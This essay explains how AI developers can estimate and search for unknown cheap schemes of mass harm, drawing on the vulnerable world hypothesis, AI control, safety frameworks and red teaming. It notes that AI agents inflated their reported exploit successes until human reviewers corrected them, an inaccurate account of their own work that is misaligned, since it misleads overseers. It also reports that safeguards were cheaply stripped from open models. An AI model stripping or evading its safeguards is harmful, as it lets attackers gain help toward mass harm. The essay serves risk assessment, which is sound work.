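# Managing the risk that an AI system could help find cheap routes to mass harm

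## What it means not to know which cheap destructive schemes exist

A cheap destructive scheme is a way of causing mass harm that an individual or small group could carry out with modest money, skill and materials. Developers of general-purpose AI systems worry about such schemes because a system that explains science, writes software and plans projects for ordinary users can also do so for someone who wants to commit mass murder. They therefore test before release whether the system would help with the dangers they know about.

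Developers can test an AI system only for schemes that someone has thought of. A scheme is listed if the developer has described it and tests for it, and unlisted if the developer has not thought of it, perhaps because nobody has discovered it. For a listed scheme, the developer can write a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where the AI system would help. The developer cannot write one for an unlisted scheme but still has to decide whether to release the system.

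In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet where mass destruction is easy but the inhabitants don't know it. The air is carbon dioxide, and the sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so nobody there has ever seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to strip the oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a fire, once started, would sustain itself and spread across the sand. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they learned a good deal of chemistry, after which starting the fire would be trivial.

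Nielsen's example from Earth is Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry. Leahy said of the atomic project, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." But other people already understood what he got wrong, so his mistake better illustrates a developer whose list of destructive schemes is too short than a world where nobody has made the discovery yet.

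### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has never drawn a black ball to luck rather than care. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it.

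Nick Bostrom's main illustration in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an altered history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce. Suppose instead that a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he must persuade other physicists to stop publishing. If he withholds the reason, few will listen, and if he gives it, he spreads the knowledge. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from true information becoming known. A government ban on nuclear physics also fails, because some of the dismissed physicists guess the reason for it and scientists abroad discover the method independently. Confiscating the materials fails too, since glass and metal are everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people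 who want to see what would happen then destroy one city after another.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Many cheap destructive schemes would fall short of that threshold, but a developer has reason to care about far smaller events. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all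 confident that it is false.

In his account, a scheme that is harder to carry out can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

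The easier a scheme is to carry out, the less it matters that almost nobody wants to use it. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it the apocalyptic residual. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in ten million would destroy a city given the means. If only a thousand specialists have the means, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about one in ten thousand. If a hundred million people have the means and the same share are willing, the expected number is ten, and the chance that there are none is below one in twenty thousand. In general, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the share of willing people and *N* is the number who are able.

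The formula assumes that willingness and ability are independent, but so far they seem not to have been. Nielsen (2025) remarks in *ASI existential risk* that people who want to bring about an apocalypse are often mentally ill and not very competent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was an exception. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and it ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than its leaders wanted. Nielsen worries that AI would make such groups more competent, which would bring willingness and ability closer to being independent.

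Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, accepts less of this argument. Bostrom holds that a general defence against easy mass destruction would require ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance, which Brewer thinks is a bad idea at present. Brewer points out that some people who might use such a weapon want something other than destruction, so governments can bargain with them. That leaves a much smaller group who want destruction for its own sake and can't be bargained with. This is a fair correction to *p*, though it helps most where a scheme does limited damage each time and least where a single success would cause mass harm.

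### Recipes for ruin and obedient systems

Nielsen calls the worst of these schemes "recipes for ruin". They are simple, easy to carry out and nearly impossible to govern, and they could end humanity or at least do catastrophic, world-changing damage. The term emphasizes the instructions, which are what an AI system produces.

In his 2025 talk, Nielsen concludes that the danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task, lies in the power it confers. Even a perfectly obedient system would confer that power on whoever gives it orders. Many people who work on AI safety would resist this conclusion. Public argument about superintelligence mostly concerns a system that escapes human control. People who find that implausible then dismiss the whole danger, and Nielsen thinks they have looked for it in the wrong place.

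Nielsen grants that training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests has worked to some extent, but he objects that deep understanding of nature serves good and bad ends alike. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. A system good enough to deliver the benefits will therefore have ready access to the dangerous knowledge. Refusals then have to hold everywhere, but militaries, open-source groups and people who value truth without limits will restrict their systems differently or not at all. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an existing open model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

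Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that institutions adapt. Humanity has mostly let innovation run and dealt with problems as they appeared, and this has worked for thousands of technologies. He expects it to keep working in the short term but to fail if capabilities jump faster than institutions can respond. His argument assumes that superintelligence has already arrived. The weaker systems that developers have to judge today confer power in varying degrees, so developers try to measure how much.

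### Postponing the problem, and watching things

*Handling destructive technology* (Paul Christiano, 2016) considers what work on obedience achieves if obedience is not enough. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later became head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, used "AI control" to mean, roughly, getting powerful AI systems to do what their operators want. He conceded that solving it only delays the inevitable. He reasoned that if society learns to prevent anyone from deploying a catastrophic technology before powerful AI arrives, nobody will build an uncontrolled AI. If society never learns to do this, some later technology will destroy it even if AI control is solved.

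Christiano nonetheless thought the work valuable, because controlled AI would make the coordination easier. Let *P*₁ be the probability that society coordinates before dangerous AI arrives, and *P*₂ the probability that it does so before the next destructive technology after that. If no such technology is coming, the value of solving control is 1 − *P*₁, the whole chance of failing to coordinate in time. If one is coming, the value is only *P*₂ − *P*₁. With made-up probabilities of 0.1 for *P*₁ and 0.6 for *P*₂, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Christiano claimed that it falls by no more than half. One reader found that far too optimistic, since Christiano had argued in the essay only that AI might help coordination as much as it helps destruction. The objection has force, because the model includes no reason to expect a high *P*₂.

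The coordination might involve monitoring things rather than people, which Christiano (2018) favours in the title of a later essay, *Surveil things, not people*. He warns there that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources, freely used, is enough to destroy the world easily, and says that society needs significant changes to cope. He had already sketched a mechanism in his replies to readers under *Recent AI control posts*, the roundup that announced the 2016 essay. He imagined a single agency with exclusive access to all technology invented after 1950, which would guard chip plants, data centres and factories. He argued that the agency would not need to watch everyone, because building a parallel industry in secret takes hundreds of people, and police already watch criminal groups of that size.

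Several appalled readers asked who could remove such an agency from power, and pointed out that nuclear controls had not stopped North Korea. Christiano answered that he was describing something imaginable, not recommending it, and that the controls had stopped most actors, though not all.

For cheap schemes, though, his proposal has a gap that the debate over liberty did not address. Guarding things works when a scheme needs something scarce. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, once told a writer that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, but declined to describe it. Nielsen recounts that the published remark prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is still so hard to get. In "easy nukes" no ingredient is scarce, so guarding the ingredients would mean guarding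 things as common as window panes. If an AI system is what makes an otherwise obscure scheme cheap, however, the system itself is scarce and can be guarded, at least while its developer keeps it on its own computers. This is not possible with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

### How developers handle the dangers they know

A developer cannot supply the coordination that Christiano had in mind, but it decides what its own system will do and for whom. Its published policy on this is a safety framework, which links capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. It is a more rigorous way to raise the old objection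 that people could just look the information up. Safeguards make misuse harder, and include trained refusals, classifiers (separate models that read requests or answers and block or flag certain kinds) and trusted access, which limits a capability to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

A framework is like the rules a locksmith school publishes because burglars might enrol. Anyone may take the course on front doors, but the school will check students' identities and employers before teaching them to open bank safes. The step up to safes is the threshold, and the checks are the safeguards. If people who have only watched free videos can open a front door as fast as the school's graduates, the beginners' course gives burglars no uplift. But a bright beginner might use that course to work out a flaw in every hotel lock in the country. The rules require checks only for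 safes, because nobody had thought about hotels.

To catch the hotel locks in advance, the school would have to ask some inventive people to look for the most harmful uses of what it teaches. The equivalent for an AI system is open-ended red teaming, in which people or models look for any serious harm, not only those on a list. When the findings are bad enough, or too thin to support a decision, the developer can brake by delaying, narrowing or stopping the training, release or use of the system. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that Christiano has come to favour braking early. He thinks AI development should probably slow down now, until the security, governance and risk management needed to brake at critical moments are in place. 80,000 Hours also reports that OpenAI found its model Astra alarmingly good at hacking, paused its biggest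 training project, and later released Astra although tests could not prove it safe. Judging that release requires distinguishing between having no evidence that a system has a dangerous capability and ruling the capability out, which takes enough evidence that the system lacks it.

### Four questions

"Could this system help someone cause a catastrophe?" is too large a question to answer in one piece. It splits into four:

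1. Does a cheap destructive scheme exist?
2. Would the system help someone find it or carry it out?
3. Would someone try?
4. Would the safeguards fail?

Harm that the developer could have prevented occurs only if the answer to all of these questions is yes. Separating the questions is useful because the developer's ignorance differs from one to the next.

No test of the AI system can settle whether a cheap destructive scheme exists, because that is a fact about the world. The answer can also change. Nielsen at first thought it depended only on the laws of physics and current technology, then noticed that accidents of history matter too. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on what existing immune systems can fight off. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that appear with a discovery and disappear when a defence becomes affordable. People disagree widely about how likely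 it is that undiscovered schemes exist.

An AI system could help people carry out a scheme or find one, and a developer can pass a system on the first kind of help while knowing nothing about the second. For a listed scheme, the developer can measure how much better people carry out the steps with the system than without it. An undiscovered scheme has no steps to test, and the help that matters comes earlier, when someone is trying to find it. Taylor's remarks suggest that even a little help of this kind may be enough. He said that a simple method existed and gave a rough idea of what a crude bomb needs, but kept the design to himself, and others still worked out designs of their own.

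The chance that someone will try a destructive scheme depends on people the developer will mostly never meet, and it changes as knowledge of the scheme spreads. Nobody can attempt a scheme before anyone knows of it. A first attack would make it widely known, and Bostrom expects that more of the residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would act once doing so had become a familiar option.

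A developer knows its safeguards best because it built them, but it mainly knows how they perform against schemes it has already listed. A classifier trained to detect requests about known weapons may not flag a conversation that leads to an unknown one, because the conversation may look like ordinary chemistry or software engineering. Identity checks depend less on the topic, but the developer still has to decide which capabilities require them.

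## Judging how likely it is that undiscovered schemes exist

A developer that declines to estimate how likely it is that undiscovered schemes exist still acts on an implicit estimate. If it tests for the dangers on its list and then releases the system, it is acting as though the chance were close to zero. It would do better to write down a number, however rough, and its reasons, so that others can challenge them.

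A probability estimate needs a definite question. A developer might ask whether there is a currently unknown way for five people with ordinary laboratory or programming skills to kill ten thousand people within a year on a budget of $50,000. These limits are only examples, and each developer has to choose its own, because a budget ten times larger or a death toll ten times smaller could change the answer a great deal.

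Suppose an idea for such a scheme must work in principle, use only materials that people can buy, need only ordinary skill, and succeed after a few trials. If one idea in ten meets any given condition, and the conditions are independent, then the share of ideas that meet all four, *q*, is one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of *n* possible ideas meets them all is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, the same formula as for the chance of at least one willing attacker. That is about 1 per cent for a hundred ideas and 63 per cent for ten thousand. But the conditions may be correlated. If every idea that uses only materials people can buy also needs only ordinary skill, *q* rises to one in 1,000, and the chance for a hundred ideas rises to nearly 10 per cent.

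All these figures are made up, and nobody knows the real *q* or *n*, so the formula can't produce the estimate by itself. It does help show where people disagree. Those who expect undiscovered schemes to exist mostly focus on how many ideas nobody has had yet, while those who doubt it mostly focus on the hurdles.

### When experts were wrong

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". A newspaper report of the speech prompted Leo Szilard to think of the nuclear chain reaction. Even in 1939, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi had a reactor sustaining a chain reaction by the end of 1942.

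Careful calculation is usually more reliable than a dismissive remark. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would heat the nitrogen in the air until it fused, igniting the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this wouldn't happen, because the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, confirmed his conclusion.

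In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

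Two calculations are too few to show how reliable such calculations are. But the Bravo designers went wrong by leaving out a reaction that mattered, and checking their arithmetic would not have exposed the omission. Bethe could have made the same kind of mistake. When Los Alamos scientists wrote up the full argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere in 1946, they still asked for more work because they had so little experimental data to support it. If a specialist tells a developer that some class of scheme is impossible, the developer should therefore ask how large an error it would take to change that conclusion, and who has looked for missing effects.

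These episodes show that experts can be overconfident, but they don't show that cheap schemes exist. Turning the chain reaction into a weapon took an enormous government programme. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a better precedent for a cheap scheme. Nineteen men with small blades killed nearly 3,000 people, and the official US inquiry estimated that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000. The plot needed no new science. Some officials had considered that aircraft might be used as weapons, but airline security was still designed for hijackers who wanted to land and bargain. The scheme also became much less effective almost at once. Passengers on the fourth plane fought back after learning what had happened to the others, and airlines later fitted stronger cockpit doors.

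Nielsen (2023) writes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that it is far from clear that there is no trivially easy recipe for ending humanity, since people may not have been clever enough to find one. He also recalls that many of the worst predictions from his youth, about problems such as overpopulation and acid rain, did not come true. He came to think that pessimists often mistake "I don't know of a solution" for "there is no solution". Optimists can make a similar mistake if they conclude that no easy recipe for mass harm exists because they don't know of one.

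Billions of people have burned, mixed, brewed and bred things over the centuries. If one careless step with household goods could destroy a city, somebody would probably have taken it by now. This is good evidence that the very simplest schemes don't exist. It is much weaker evidence against a scheme with six deliberate steps, none of which anyone would take by chance, and it is no evidence against a scheme that would have killed everyone, because if anyone had stumbled on it, we wouldn't be here to consider the question.

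### Materials, skill and trials

In an interview with RAND, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. But her team also found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap, and she says that testing the risk from end to end is really hard. The remaining steps are real barriers, but nobody can say exactly how much they would hinder an attacker.

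Guerra includes motive among the barriers. Motive affects how much harm to expect, but not whether a scheme exists. If a developer lowers its estimate that a scheme exists because few people are murderous, and then lowers it again when considering whether anyone would try, it counts the rarity of murderous people twice.

An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, argues that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but cannot invent a new virus from scratch. The author, who works on AI-aided bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, rejects both the story in which AI invents a virus that ends civilisation and the view that virus design is too hard for AI to matter.

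The author's main evidence is an experiment at Stanford, where researchers trained a model to design whole viruses after removing every virus that infects humans from its training data. About 5 per cent of the designs were viable, and each of those was at least 92 per cent identical to an existing virus. Turning a design into a replicating virus also took a lot of manual work. If the author is right, the AI-aided biological schemes to expect in the near term are mostly variations on known viruses. That should reassure developers somewhat, because they can describe and test for many of these schemes in advance.

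The essay also reports a trial in which researchers asked more than a hundred people, many of them college students, to attempt four laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of recreating a virus. Some could use language models such as ChatGPT-5, and the rest had the internet but no language models. A few people in each group succeeded, and the models made no real difference to overall success. But ChatGPT-5 is now more than a year old, and the trial tested help with carrying out known work, not with finding a new scheme.

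People who expect undiscovered schemes reasonably object that this evidence comes from methods already known. A known method of mass killing that needed neither rare materials nor unusual skill would probably have been used by now, or governments would have guarded against it. The known methods that remain are therefore mostly hard, and their difficulty is a poor guide to how hard an undiscovered scheme would be.

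A single advance can also lower several hurdles at once. According to the War on the Rocks essay, about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. The average number of designs a team must make and test per success therefore fell from about a thousand to about two. Better prediction thus also saved materials and labour, although nobody had set out to reduce those. The essay treats hands-on skill as another barrier, but by its own account tens of thousands of workers have that skill.

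Skeptics can fairly respond that designing a virus is much harder than designing a protein that binds to its target, and that turning a virus into a weapon is harder still. An attacker would have to get many things right at once, and could not test in secret whether the virus spreads between people.

### The hidden flaws in Firefox and Linux

People used to have much the same argument about software, and they have since been able to check. The web browser Firefox seemed likely to have few serious flaws left, because its code is public and specialists had spent more than two decades reviewing it and feeding it random inputs to make it crash.

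Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its Claude model to search the code of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that the search found 14 high-severity bugs, and predicts "a substantial backlog of now-discoverable bugs" across widely used software. Mozilla then searched the code with other models, including the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 flaws in one month, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one bug that had been there for 15 years and another for 20. Anthropic also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

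On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to company figures reported by CNA, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. The company says the model also helped write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack, for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, an operating system that runs phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. It says 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

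In the Linux run described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of AI agents picked out the roughly 7 per cent of the code that mattered for security and that an ordinary user could reach. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs in that code within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated virtual machines in 30 hours. Exploit-writing agents then produced 1,169 attacks, exploiting 948 separate flaws, that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* notes that an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the machine.

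All the totals come from OpenAI itself, which also had to correct its agents' claims. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of those attacks had worked through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned.

Outside sources support the Firefox claim fairly well. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that the model found previously unknown high-severity flaws even after Mozilla had hardened the browser with several generations of AI models. Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 159, released on 27 October, credits OpenAI with 41 of the 167 flaws fixed, all of them high severity. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* breaks that down into 34 for OpenAI's Codex Security agent and 7 for an OpenAI researcher,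 who also had 9 in the previous release. KultureGeek's *Firefox 159 est disponible pour corriger 167 failles de sécurité* gives the same count for Firefox 159. Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla has fixed more than 60 of OpenAI's findings. None of those credits names GPT-6 Cyber, so they support the rough scale of the claim better than the exact number or the model's part in it.

Totals for a whole release need more care because Mozilla used to publish one entry for a batch of memory bugs found by its own staff and now publishes one for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

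The Linux figures have less support. Ten days after the run began, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the flaws and were preparing patches for 43 more, which is good evidence that those were real. Another 299 were under public discussion. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says that OpenAI's report reads like guerrilla marketing, but that nobody should ignore the results. The figure of 588 unknown flaws still depends on OpenAI's own account. It is easier to accept that the underlying ability has grown, because the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model from which OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber, on real attack tasks against current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 63 per cent success rate on the easy tasks, compared with 14 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

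Even on a cautious reading, one of the most closely examined programs in the world contained hundreds of serious flaws that skilled people had missed. Each stronger searcher found more of them. If last year's experts or models stopped finding anything new in a field, a developer can't conclude that nothing is left to find.

### From software to physical harm

People make mistakes when they write software, so nobody doubted that Firefox had undiscovered flaws, and the only dispute was over how many. There is no similar reason to expect that chemistry or biology allows a cheap way to kill ten thousand people. A software flaw also falls far short of a cheap way to cause mass harm. Attackers have exploited serious flaws for decades, and no known cyberattack has killed thousands of people.

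Physical trials are slow, too. OpenAI's agents could test 2,308 leads in 30 hours because each test ran on a virtual machine that cost little and could crash harmlessly. A group that tested one physical lead a week, a hypothetical but generous pace, would need 44 years to test that many. It would also use up materials, risk injury and give neighbours and suppliers many chances to notice.

That comparison assumes that attackers must test most of their leads. About three-quarters of the software leads were reproducible, and someone whose leads were that good would expect a success within the first two tries. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems can predict physical results as reliably as they can find faults in code. A model can't read a living cell the way it can read every line of a program, although the improvement in protein design suggests that the gap is closing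 for some tasks.

Repairs differ even more. Mozilla can send a corrected browser to its users within weeks, though a commenter in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* argues that language models have made software flaws much easier to find without making them as easy to fix. In May 2026 a second researcher came across part of a Linux flaw that developers were keeping secret, and its details came out before the patches were ready. By 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was reporting that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, though he added that this "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

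The human immune system and a country's water mains can't be updated the way software can. A defence against a newly found physical scheme might take years, and knowledge of the scheme is a hazard until the defence is ready. This delay is a reason to expect more harm from a physical scheme if one exists, but it isn't evidence that undiscovered schemes are common.

Some schemes could exploit flaws in the software that runs infrastructure. The industrial security company Dragos put an OpenAI model on a mock power plant network and told it almost nothing. The model identified the industrial equipment and found two previously unknown flaws in the software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed settings and control logic. An attacker would have to do much more to cause a blackout, and most blackouts do not kill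 thousands of people. Still, a scheme against poorly defended infrastructure might need no laboratory or rare materials, and attackers could rehearse much of it on a computer. A developer should estimate the likelihood that such schemes exist separately, and set it higher than for new biological or chemical ones.

### What should raise or lower the estimate

Several people who know different fields should each write down an estimate before they discuss it. If a virologist says 1 per cent and a security researcher says 30, finding out which hurdle they disagree about is more useful than averaging their estimates. The evidence so far does not justify a very low or very high estimate. Someone would have to know a great deal about ideas that nobody has had to say one in a million, and a few stories about physicists being surprised and one about hijacked planes are not enough to support 90 per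 cent for a new physical scheme.

New evidence should then multiply the odds that a scheme exists by how much more likely that evidence would be if one existed than if none did. For illustration, a starting estimate of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. If a finding is three times as likely when a scheme exists, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. If it is half as likely, they become 1 to 38, or a little under 3 per cent.

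The figure for physical schemes should rise if an AI system finds a harmful physical effect that specialists did not expect. OpenAI says that its agents used ten methods of attack on Linux that were new to the outside experts it consulted, and a similar report from chemistry or biology would be much more worrying. The figure should also rise if working virus designs begin to differ more from known viruses than the Stanford ones did, or if laboratories that run themselves become common, which the War on the Rocks essay predicts for the 2030s. If two groups independently find the same dangerous idea, that suggests similar ideas are easy to find.

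Better defences should lower the estimate, because a scheme is no longer cheap once its materials are hard to buy. The War on the Rocks essay mentions an open letter, signed by former military department secretaries and heads of large AI companies, that calls for a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. Such a law would put some biological schemes out of reach, including some that nobody has thought of. Another trial in which novices fail, this time with current models, would also be some reason to lower the estimate. A serious search of one field by capable people and models that found nothing would be another, but only for that field and for searchers of about that ability.

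Other news should hardly change the estimate of how likely undiscovered schemes are. Finding another hundred flaws in Firefox would teach people little more about software and almost nothing about biological viruses. A year without an attack is also weak evidence about schemes that nobody has found.

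## Searching for threats that are not on the list

A search that finds nothing is evidence against an undiscovered scheme only if the search could have found one. A developer learns almost nothing if its staff spend an afternoon thinking about new dangers and find none. It learns more if capable people search for several months with its best model, though it is easy to overstate how much.

### Working outward from known threats

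Threat modelling usually starts with a harm and works back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, for example, writes scenarios for each catastrophe it worries about and maps the chains of events that could lead to it. In one of these catastrophes, an AI system carries out every step of a break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Beside the scenario, Meta lists the abilities a system would need to do this.

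To find unlisted schemes, a developer can take an existing threat model and change one part at a time. It might ask what would happen if the attacker chose a different target, used a cheaper material or had no laboratory. This method finds variants of known schemes, which may be most of what attackers gain from AI-aided biology in the near term. It is unlikely to find a scheme unlike any on the list.

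Staff can find more unlisted threats by starting from what the system can do. When a new model becomes much better at something, such as predicting how materials behave, they can write down the hard steps this makes easier in any field, then ask whether one of those steps was all that kept an ordinary person from causing mass harm. For example, someone who had started from the fact that flight schools teach strangers to steer airliners might have thought of the September 2001 plot before it happened.

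An expert panel can search in both directions and costs little. Members should write down their ideas alone before they meet, because the first confident speaker tends to set the topic for everyone else. The organiser should choose people who have seen different things go wrong, such as a toxicologist, a water engineer and an insurance investigator, because a panel of three virologists will mostly think of viruses.

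Even a varied panel draws on what has already happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for people's habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing they know of.

In open-ended red teaming, the searchers use the AI system itself. The developer should give them a version that doesn't refuse, along with the tools a determined user could assemble. OpenAI already plans, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to use versions that almost never refuse when it tests for the dangers it tracks. For an open-ended search, the developer should also specify the result to aim for and leave the method open. A 2024 exercise at RAND instead had teams play hostile groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask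 whether the same teams would later have settled on a deadlier weapon, or found other ways to use the model to cause mass harm. The exercise could not answer the second question, because the organisers had chosen the kind of attack in advance.

Unlike an ordinary test, an open-ended search has no answer key, so specialists have to judge whether each lead would work, without testing it. Assessing the leads can take longer than finding them. If a week of red teaming produces 300 leads, and each takes an expert half a day to assess (both figures are invented), the developer needs 150 days of expert time. A developer that pays only for the red teaming won't know which leads matter.

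### Writing scenarios and estimating the losses

Carpenter and colleagues propose a more formal search, which they call dark speculation. They borrow the idea from a US government programme on terrorism insurance. The programme sends insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack, including its exact place and time, and asks what it would cost them.

In dark speculation, an agency writes a story about an AI-related catastrophe and passes it to a separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. The underwriters, who also keep up with real events, estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The agency adds their estimates to the running total, publishes the story and the figures, and starts another story.

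Each story has to be a chain of events with no missing steps. In the most useful stories, the catastrophe would not have happened if a person or machine had acted differently earlier on. The developer can then see where a safeguard might work.

The mathematics sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those known to God alone. Speculation moves events from the last group into the second. Suppose that catastrophes of kind *k* happen at random, λₖ times a year on average, and each costs ξₖ on average. The expected yearly loss from that kind is then λₖξₖ. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still notice an imagined catastrophe of kind *k*, with probability πₖ. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by

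Σ (1 − πₖ) λₖ ξₖ,

where the sum covers every imagined kind. For illustration, an event that happens once in a thousand years and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of $50 million a year. If the analyst had a one in five chance of thinking of it, the estimate is $40 million a year too low on average.

Carpenter and colleagues also prove that this analyst will underestimate how much losses vary. The advantage of speculating is largest in the early rounds, and it shrinks if the other analyst gradually learns to imagine the same events. Random errors in the underwriters' loss figures make the total less precise but don't shift its average.

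These are proofs about a model, and the main one follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Those assumptions are that the imagined catastrophes are real possibilities, that the underwriters price them correctly on average, and that the analyst who doesn't speculate can't price them better. The proofs don't show that a team of writers would think of the scheme that matters. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. If underwriters make this mistake, their errors won't cancel out, and every new story will push the total too high. Carpenter and colleagues expect the opposite, that spelling out an implausible catastrophe will restrain exaggerated fears of it. Only a trial could settle which happens more often.

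The total also leaves out threats that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what remains.

For a developer, the most obvious problem is publication, because a complete account of a cheap destructive scheme is a set of instructions. The developer can keep the repeated rounds and the separation between writers and estimators, but it should not publish the stories. It can also divide the estimating so that only the few people who judge whether a scheme would work read its steps. Those who estimate the losses can work from the number of victims and how soon doctors could treat them.

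### How selection rules leave unlisted schemes out

A search is of little use if the developer's own rules keep its findings off the list. OpenAI watches some capabilities most closely and measures them before each major release. It calls these Tracked Categories, and they are currently biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, and an unlisted scheme fails most of them.

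| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How an unlisted scheme fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to severe harm | Fails until someone thinks of the pathway |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Fails, because nobody knows which steps to test |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Fails, because there is no threat model |
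| Net new | Nobody can bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI | Unclear |
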